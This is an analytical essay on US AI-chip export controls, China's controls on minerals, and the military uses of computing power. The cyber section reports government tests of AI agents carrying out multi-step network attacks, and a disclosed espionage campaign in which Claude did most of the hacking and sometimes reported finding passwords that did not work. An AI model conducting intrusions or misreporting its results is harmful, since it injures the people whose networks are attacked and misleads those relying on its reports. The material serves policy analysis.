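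One of Farrell and Newman's main examples was SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, and Iran then struggled to collect payment for its oil. Farrell and Newman expected states that feared such treatment to look for ways around hubs like SWIFT.

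The United States has a similar hold over AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but it uses American machines and design software, and the United States claims legal authority over foreign products made with such technology. If TSMC defied that law, it would risk losing its supply of equipment.

The US controls apply to China's civilian companies as well as its armed forces. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, denying chips only to the armed forces would not have worked, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives them access to the best commercial AI. Chinese leaders can reasonably see controls this broad as an attempt to hold back the whole economy.

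### American rules from 2022 to early 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the chip controls. It measures a chip's computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It does half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but each is twice as long, so the TPP is the same.

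The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for relying on connection speed and for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

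Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that in October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its test of how fast a chip connects to other chips, so a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. BIS (2023) said the change was meant to limit China's ability to modernise its military. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, making it poor for training but good for inference. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

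The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule would have let close allies buy AI chips freely, set a limit for each country in a large middle group, and allowed embargoed countries to buy almost none. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

In December 2025, President Trump opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and better memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January. BIS would now judge each licence application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips. Under conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may ship China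 at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote use. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) adds that the chips must pass through the United States for testing and are subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

### The rule on renting chips

Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips rented access to them instead. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which the speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100s. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing power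 was not an export, because the owner ships nothing to the customer.

BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November. It filed the text the next day, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that it provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China. (The rule also covers Macau, other countries under an American arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is in any of these places.) The threshold equals

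12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. The same training would have taken about five months on 760 H800s. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model of that size on rented chips below the threshold, but today's leading models need far more computing power.

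Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", sites that share work and data as a single system. A company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It could use the chips for inference but could not easily train one large model on them, because connecting the sites would make BIS count them together.

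The controls also apply after delivery. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that may need its own licence. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the use, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

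BIS can enforce the rule only if it knows who is renting chips in other countries, so it makes exporters obtain a data centre's checks on its customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. BIS is using surveillance, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, to enforce a chokepoint. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

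One exception will be hard to police. It allows a data centre to provide chips to a Chinese company for a commercial recommender system, such as software that chooses which video to show next, but the company could use the same chips to train a language model overnight.

The rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS says the 2023 controls already covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Yet BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had this authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law.

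### Deny the chips or sell them?

The strongest argument for denying China AI chips is that it cannot replace them soon. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that many would have roughly doubled the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". Many members of both parties agree, as does Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also argues that the sales would help China develop better frontier models.

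Supporters of selling AI chips to China, including Trump, his adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, think that withholding them gives up leverage over China. If Chinese developers build everything on Nvidia's chips and software, they argue, Huawei will lack the customers it needs to fund the development of better chips. The United States would earn the revenue and could still cut China off in a crisis. Farrell and Newman's reasoning supports this argument, because a hub keeps its power only while others use it.

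But a buyer that is cut off keeps the chips it has, so each sale gives China computing power now in return for American influence over its later purchases. The United States would also have to time the cutoff well, since a government that expected one would stockpile chips.

Selling chips to make a rival dependent on them also requires the rival to accept that dependence. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and discouraged companies from buying the H20. Beijing has reportedly told companies that it will approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

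Sales have therefore been lower than either side of the American debate assumed. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. Even if all of them had been H200s, that would be only about two-thirds of the rate the reported orders implied. The American limit would also have prevented Nvidia from filling those orders, because Nvidia would have had to ship four million H200s to US customers first.

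### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Smugglers have brought some restricted chips into China. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 policy, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of the number Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled into China by then. In 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with helping to send restricted servers to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty, according to the Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

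Renting will probably matter more from now on. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggling. The forecast predates the November rule. If it was right, strict enforcement could deprive China of far more computing power than ending all smuggling would.

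Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones despite having fewer chips. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, and by seven months on average. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to its American rivals when it was released in 2026. A White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand, but the Chinese government disputes the allegations.

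The gap between Chinese and American models has been smaller than a rough calculation based on chips would predict. China has about a seventh of America's compute. For several years the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, and at that rate a country whose largest run was a seventh the size of its rival's would be about fourteen months behind. The average gap has been half that. Part of the difference may arise because total compute is a poor guide to the size of a single training run, but published research and efficient methods clearly help Chinese developers too. American officials also accuse several Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) without permission, which China denies. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation.

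The United States would have led in compute even without controls. In February 2025 Alibaba announced plans to spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Amazon's capital spending in 2025 alone was more than twice that. But the controls clearly hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money, and the orders for two million H200s suggest that other Chinese companies had money to spend too.

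China's investment in substitutes also began before the controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and the fund's third round, in 2024, was about as large as the first two together. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, when the research firm TechInsights found one in a bitcoin-mining machine. The October controls therefore came too late to start this work, although many people took the 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a phone Huawei released in September 2023 as proof that they had backfired. Earlier American restrictions did contribute, by pushing Huawei towards SMIC.

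The controls increased demand for Chinese chips. Chinese cloud companies had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia's best chips. They now have several reasons to do so, including pressure from their own government. The prospect of tighter rules also encouraged stockpiling. Esposito and Sergi write that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again in 2024.

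### China's controls on minerals

China has its own chokepoints in the supply of critical minerals. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its chip controls and added 140 companies and other organisations to a trade blacklist, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and other products.

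In October 2025, after the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, China extended its export controls to more rare earths. It also claimed authority over some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, much as the United States had claimed authority over chips made in Taiwan. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce at Busan, in South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls and its ban on gallium and other minerals, while the United States reduced some tariffs and suspended its extension of the blacklist. China's controls had won a concession on American export controls as well as on tariffs.

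The parts of the truce expire on different days, and some Chinese controls were never suspended. The tariff truce runs to 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals to US* (2026) reports that on 24 November China prolonged the suspension of its gallium ban by two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that China still bans dual-use exports to American military users. In World Journal's *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that the November extension does not cover heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which defence companies need for magnets.

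| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

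China extended the suspension of its gallium ban even though its Commerce Ministry had said that the American rule on renting chips violated understandings between Trump and Xi. It had extended the pause on its wider rare-earth controls earlier in November. China seems to be waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the chip-rental rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A planned American tariff on countries with excess manufacturing capacity could upset the truce before any new chip rule does.

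Mineral controls are evaded too. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had surged after China's ban. The United States is also looking for substitutes, and from January 2027 its procurement rules will bar defence contractors from using a range of materials from China. But new mines and refineries take years to build.

### Security, time or a stronger rival?

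The clearest benefit the United States has gained from export controls is time. The controls have helped keep China's compute far below America's and China's best models some months behind. How long this lead lasts depends on whether the controls make China's own chip supply grow faster.

Suppose China would start with three times as much compute if it could buy American chips as it would under export controls. Suppose also that its compute would double every year with American chips, but grow 2.5-fold every year under controls because they would spur Chinese industry. The advantage of controls would disappear when (2.5 ÷ 2)^*t* = 3, which takes about five years. If controls raised the annual growth factor only to 2.2, it would take more than eleven. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who expect AI to transform military power soon tend to favour controls, while those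 who expect slower change have more reason to worry about what Chinese industry may become.

There is little sign so far that export controls have made China a stronger rival in chips, since Huawei still makes only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. But China has become a more formidable rival by learning how much pressure it can exert with its minerals. American weapons makers need some of those minerals now, while the military benefit of a lead in AI is still mostly a forecast.

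The case that denying China chips has made the United States more secure is therefore weak. The United States could use the time to secure its mineral supply, protect its AI models from theft and depend less on Taiwan for chips, which would make it safer whether or not China caught up. It has started work on minerals and on moving some chip production, but both will take years, and the current pause in China's own controls ends in January.

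## How does computing power become military power?

The case for denying China AI chips assumes that having more chips makes a country's armed forces stronger. Computing power can help armed forces in at least six ways, but a shortage of large data centres is not the main obstacle to most of them.

| Use | Do large data centres limit it? | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and targeting | Partly, mostly on classified networks | Demonstrated in war, but nobody has published a measure of how much it helps |
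| Command and logistics | Little so far | Demonstrated for planning tools, speculative for AI that out-thinks enemy commanders |
| Drones | No, because they run on small onboard chips | Demonstrated |
| Cyber operations | Increasingly | Demonstrated in spying and in tests, plausible as a weapon of war |
| Weapons research | Yes for simulation, unclear for discovery by AI | Demonstrated for simulation, speculative for AI breakthroughs |
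| Arms production | Hardly at all | Plausible |

### Intelligence and targeting

Armed forces collect far more images than people can look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites take in a day.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, speeds up this work. AI models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst confirms or rejects each one. For each confirmed target, the software ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time, and an officer chooses one and gives the order. Staff used to do this on eight or nine separate systems and move results between them by hand. Language models now also summarise intelligence reports and look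 for patterns across thousands of detections.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) gives the total as 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

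The pace of the strikes is only limited evidence that Maven made them faster, because American and allied aircraft dropped some 29,000 bombs and missiles on Iraq in about a month in 2003 without any such system. One target can take several bombs, so counts of bombs and targets are not directly comparable. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran. There is better evidence that Maven saves staff than that it increases the number of strikes.

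Maven does not yet need much of the United States' computing power. At the peak of the Iran campaign, its users consumed about 20 billion tokens a day, or 230,000 a second. Processing them would take between 40 and 1,500 Blackwell chips, based on Epoch AI's highest and lowest estimates of the chip's speed. The token count excludes the models that search images, and use was surely heavier at some hours than others. But even ten times as many chips would be a tiny share of the millions in the country.

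Yet Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in May that his biggest fear was that its computing capacity might not keep up with demand. The military cannot send secret intelligence to just any data centre, so it depends on the much smaller number of chips on classified networks. Peak daily use rose 45-fold during the campaign, and another rise of that size could require as many as 70,000 chips.

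More computing power does not help if the data is wrong. On the first day of the war a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date.

### Why faster targeting may not mean more strikes

Suppose an army's sensors produce 1,000 detections a day. Its analysts can confirm 100 of them as targets, and its units can strike 60. If AI lets the analysts confirm 800, the army can still strike only 60, because it has no more crews or munitions than before.

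| | Detections a day | Targets cleared | Targets units can strike | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| With AI only | 1,000 | 800 | 60 | 60 |
| With more crews and munitions only | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| With both | 1,000 | 800 | 300 | 300 |

AI still has some value in the second row, because the army can pick the 60 most important targets out of 800 instead of 100, or do the same work as before with fewer analysts. But AI increases the number of strikes only after the army has built up its crews and stocks. It then adds 200 strikes a day, which neither the AI nor the munitions could have achieved alone.

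Striking faster also uses up missiles sooner. If the army has 9,000 missiles and fires one at each target, they last 150 days at 60 strikes a day and 30 days at 300. More strikes also mean more mistakes. If one cleared target in 50 is really a school or a hospital, the army hits about one a day at the slower pace and six at the faster one.

The war in Iran followed a similar pattern. After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, well below the first day's total, according to CSIS, as cited by Al-Monitor. Maven had not become slower, so the decline had other causes. Planners had probably prepared the first day's targets well in advance, and the supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets may have mattered afterwards. The published figures do not separate these causes.

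In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued more broadly that the outcome of battles depends heavily on force employment, meaning the tactics and doctrine with which an army uses its people and weapons. Since 1918 modern firepower has destroyed troops who move in the open, but armies have survived it by hiding, spreading out and coordinating infantry, tanks and artillery. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with a huge advantage in tanks and aircraft, but they lost several hundred tanks to a smaller German force with defences arranged in depth and did not break through.

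Biddle also studied a tank battle of the 1991 Gulf War in which American troops destroyed an Iraqi force with almost no losses. The Americans had thermal sights that let them see through a sandstorm, and the Iraqis had dug poor positions and posted too few lookouts. In simulations, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided those mistakes, and also when the Americans lost their sights. Better technology helped the Americans most when their enemy made mistakes that it let them exploit.

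By this reasoning, AI that finds targets will do the most damage to an army that is bad at hiding, and it will do little for an army that cannot act on what it finds. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared such an army to someone sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months in AI models has little military value, since armed forces take years to absorb new models. This is again a problem of adoption capacity, which more chips would not solve.

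### Command and logistics

A military headquarters has to decide where to send its units and how to keep them supplied with fuel, food and ammunition. Software can compare far more plans than a human staff can, and it was useful long before modern AI. In the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, the United States used a program called DART, which ran on computers far weaker than a modern phone, to schedule the movement of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later said that DART alone had repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI.

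The Pentagon wants to link the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all its services. Its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.3 billion for this, to be spent on Maven and a related system, according to CSIS. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported several problems with the effort. They concerned management rather than chip supply: the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and had not set concrete goals for it, work was duplicated, and rules restricted the sharing of data.

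China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its version "intelligentised warfare", a term that covers the use of AI in weapons, command, targeting and logistics, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The Syrian state news agency SANA reports that the US-China commission's November report describes Chinese exercises in 2026 in which AI recognised targets and allocated fire among them. Exercises show what the PLA is trying to do, but they don't show how well it would work in a war. The Pentagon judged in its 2025 report on China's military, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need.

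Pruet and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that AI could plan further ahead than an enemy can. A supply route might look safe for the next ten moves but turn out to be a trap on the twelfth. An army whose software plans twelve moves ahead would avoid a trap that an army planning only ten ahead would enter, so a modest advantage in computing power could suddenly matter a great deal. This happens in chess, where both players see the whole board. Commanders in a war work from late and partly false reports, so planning two moves further ahead may add nothing.

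### Drones

Drones have changed the war in Ukraine more than any other new weapon, and they depend little on large data centres. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Human pilots steer most of these drones by radio.

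AI helps drones mainly in the last few hundred metres of an attack, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks it with the camera and steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures come largely from people who build and use the drones, and performance varies with the weather and the target.

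The computers on these drones are cheap and weak. Ukrainian intelligence found one of Nvidia's Jetson Orin boards in a Russian attack drone in 2025. Boards in that family start at a few hundred dollars. The smallest draw at most 25 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, and have a total processing performance (TPP) of at most about 540, far below the 4,800 at which American chip controls begin. Both armies also fly drones that need no AI to get around jamming, because they trail a thin fibre-optic cable that radio jammers cannot affect.

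Developers need larger computers to train software that recognises a tank than to run it, but the model must be small enough to fit on a drone, so training takes relatively few chips. Good data is harder to get. By the end of 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of video from drones at the front. China's army has not fought a major war since 1979, and Chinese researchers regard the lack of varied real-world data as an obstacle to unmanned systems, according to SANA. It adds that China could learn from the performance of Russian drones in Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) similarly warns that military AI is tested in smaller wars and spreads from them.

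Much of this work is building machines, and American spending reflects that. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including about $9.4 billion for aircraft and $1.2 billion for software to make different systems work together. Its 2027 request reportedly included more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare.

Large computers might matter more if thousands of drones had to coordinate with one another. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe a PLA unit's request for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles with a model from DeepSeek. But a swarm that relied on a distant data centre would need a radio link to it, and drones were given onboard AI because such links can be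 jammed.

### Cyber operations

Of the six uses, hacking depends most directly on computing power. An AI agent can search a program for flaws, try an attack, read the error message and try again. More chips let it make more attempts, or let many copies attack many networks at once.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It built a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, such as stealing a password and using it to enter another machine. A human expert would need about two working days to complete the attack. AISI gave the task to seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and limited how many tokens each could use.

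With a limit of 10 million tokens, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps and the newest completed 9.8. When AISI raised the limit to 100 million tokens, models completed up to 59 per cent more steps, and it saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. These gains required no extra skill from the person running the attack. On a second simulated network, which controlled industrial machinery, even the best models completed fewer than 2 of the 7 steps on average.

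Models have improved quickly since then. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and at least one other model has since done the same.

The test network was much easier to attack than a well-protected one. It had no human defenders or software to block intruders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that AI can take over a weakly defended network by itself once it has a way in, but not that it could do the same to an air-defence system during a war.

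Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. It said the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, that a small number of the attacks had succeeded, and that Claude had sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. This is a company's account of its own product, but it points to a gap in chip controls, because the attackers used Anthropic's chips and did not need their own.

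The PLA is interested in such uses too. McFaul and Bresnick write that in March 2025 a unit in Anhui province sought a training system for cyber operations that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. The system was to include "intelligent attack" among its functions.

The military value of cyberattacks is less certain. In December 2015, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence officers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the power companies' networks, but the companies restored power within about six hours by operating switches by hand. AI could shorten the preparation and let an attacker hit many more companies at once. But the attacker would still have to time the outages for when troops or ships were ready to exploit them.

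### Weapons research

Simulation has needed the largest available computers for decades. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its scientists use simulations to assess whether old warheads still work. Their main machine, El Capitan in California, has about 44,000 processors and was the world's fastest known supercomputer when it opened in 2024. AI chips are only partly suited to this work. Simulations of explosions usually need 64-bit numbers to keep small errors from building up, but chipmakers have designed AI chips mainly for much shorter numbers.

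Chinese military researchers also want AI chips for simulation. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports that PLA-linked buyers sought Nvidia chips for uses including nuclear simulation. McFaul and Bresnick found a request from a PLA laboratory for sixteen H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Such modelling is useful for designing stealth aircraft and for detecting them. Sixteen H100s provide about 2 per cent of the computing power at which the November rule on renting chips takes effect.

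A bigger change would come if AI made discoveries itself. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI sped up research on detecting submarines tenfold, which could threaten the nuclear missiles that submarines carry. They also report that Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science by making wrong theories more useful for prediction. Nobody has good measurements that would settle whether AI will speed up science or slow it down.

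Even a good design takes time to become a weapon. Suppose a new missile takes twelve years to go from first drawings to service, including three years of design. If AI eliminated the design time, the missile would still take nine years, because engineers would have to build prototypes, test them and set up a production line. AI might shorten some of those stages too, but only by changing how work is done in workshops and on test ranges.

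### Arms production

AI can help a factory find flawed parts, predict machine failures and plan its work. These uses need only modest computing power, and they may favour China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's manufacturers produce a great deal of data when they use AI, and can improve the AI with that data. Freely available models can do much of this factory work on ordinary hardware, so chip controls may not stop China from gaining an advantage.

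There is little evidence that AI has yet increased weapons production, which is usually limited by factories and materials. An army that could find 800 targets a day would still have to wait for artillery shells. The United States made about 14,000 shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and planned to reach 100,000 by late 2025, but by early 2025 it had reached about 40,000. It had closed its last TNT factory in the 1980s, and the replacement in Kentucky will not open until about 2028.

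### How governments get computing power

Private companies own most of the world's AI chips, so armed forces mainly rent computing power from them or buy access to their models. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle the right to compete for up to $9 billion of cloud computing work, some of it on classified networks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies.

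In an emergency, the US president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to fill government orders before others. But switching computing power from serving chatbots to military use would take time. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring the time between a government's decision to use computing power and the moment it is ready. A country with fewer chips but a shorter delay might have more chips ready for military use in the first weeks of a war.

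China's government has broad legal powers over its companies, and the PLA buys from many of them. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* summarises a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one.

The PLA also tries to buy American chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 procurement records to trace a network of 374 companies and other organisations. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, had argued that China's armed forces could not rely on American chips because of the security risk. The records show that many units want them anyway, although others insist on Chinese technology.

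The known chip purchases are small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions, some with hidden military ties, bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in six and a half months. That is a tiny fraction of the number Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China. The PLA may buy more in secret, and McFaul and Bresnick say public documents cannot show the scale of its use. But most of the requests they describe are for running or adapting finished models, which takes far fewer chips than training a leading model from scratch.

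The large data centres matter earlier, when a company trains the model. McFaul and Bresnick's strongest argument for chip controls concerns this stage. DeepSeek and other companies trained their models on American-designed chips, and the PLA now wants those models for translation, flight-path analysis, propaganda and cyberattacks. If controls slow down Chinese AI companies, they should also slow down the PLA. But the effect is limited because the PLA can use any published model. In 2024, Chinese researchers with ties to the PLA described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, a free model from the American company Meta.

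### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has far more computing power than China, but in 2026 its armed forces nearly lost access to a model they were using in a war. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified American networks, and according to CSIS its Claude model provided all of Maven's language abilities. When Anthropic and the Pentagon renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which it said today's models were not reliable enough to control.

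On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts. The war with Iran began the next day, and according to news reports, American forces used Claude through Maven to fight it.

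The courts have disagreed about the designation, which rested on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that Hegseth's use of one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. The government did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

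In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their claim that the Pentagon had followed a "sham process". The supply chain risk designation still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

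The dispute changed what the Pentagon could do with the chips in the United States without changing their number. The government had plenty of power to punish Anthropic but much less to replace Claude quickly, although by May it had agreements with eight other companies for its classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had depended on a single supplier and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work.

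The PLA is less exposed to this kind of refusal when it uses published models, because DeepSeek cannot take back a file the PLA has already downloaded. American forces could do the same, but they would have to accept a weaker model as long as the best American companies keep theirs private.

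## Are the United States and China in an AI arms race?

An arms race is a competitive and abnormally fast build-up of arms by rivals, each reacting to the other. Competition between the United States and China over AI as a whole does not fit that definition, because most of the money goes into civilian products. Competition over AI weapons comes much closer. Both countries' armed forces are buying AI and studying what the other does with it. But armed forces replace old equipment all the time, and China publishes too little about its spending to settle whether this is an arms race.

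### How to recognise an arms race

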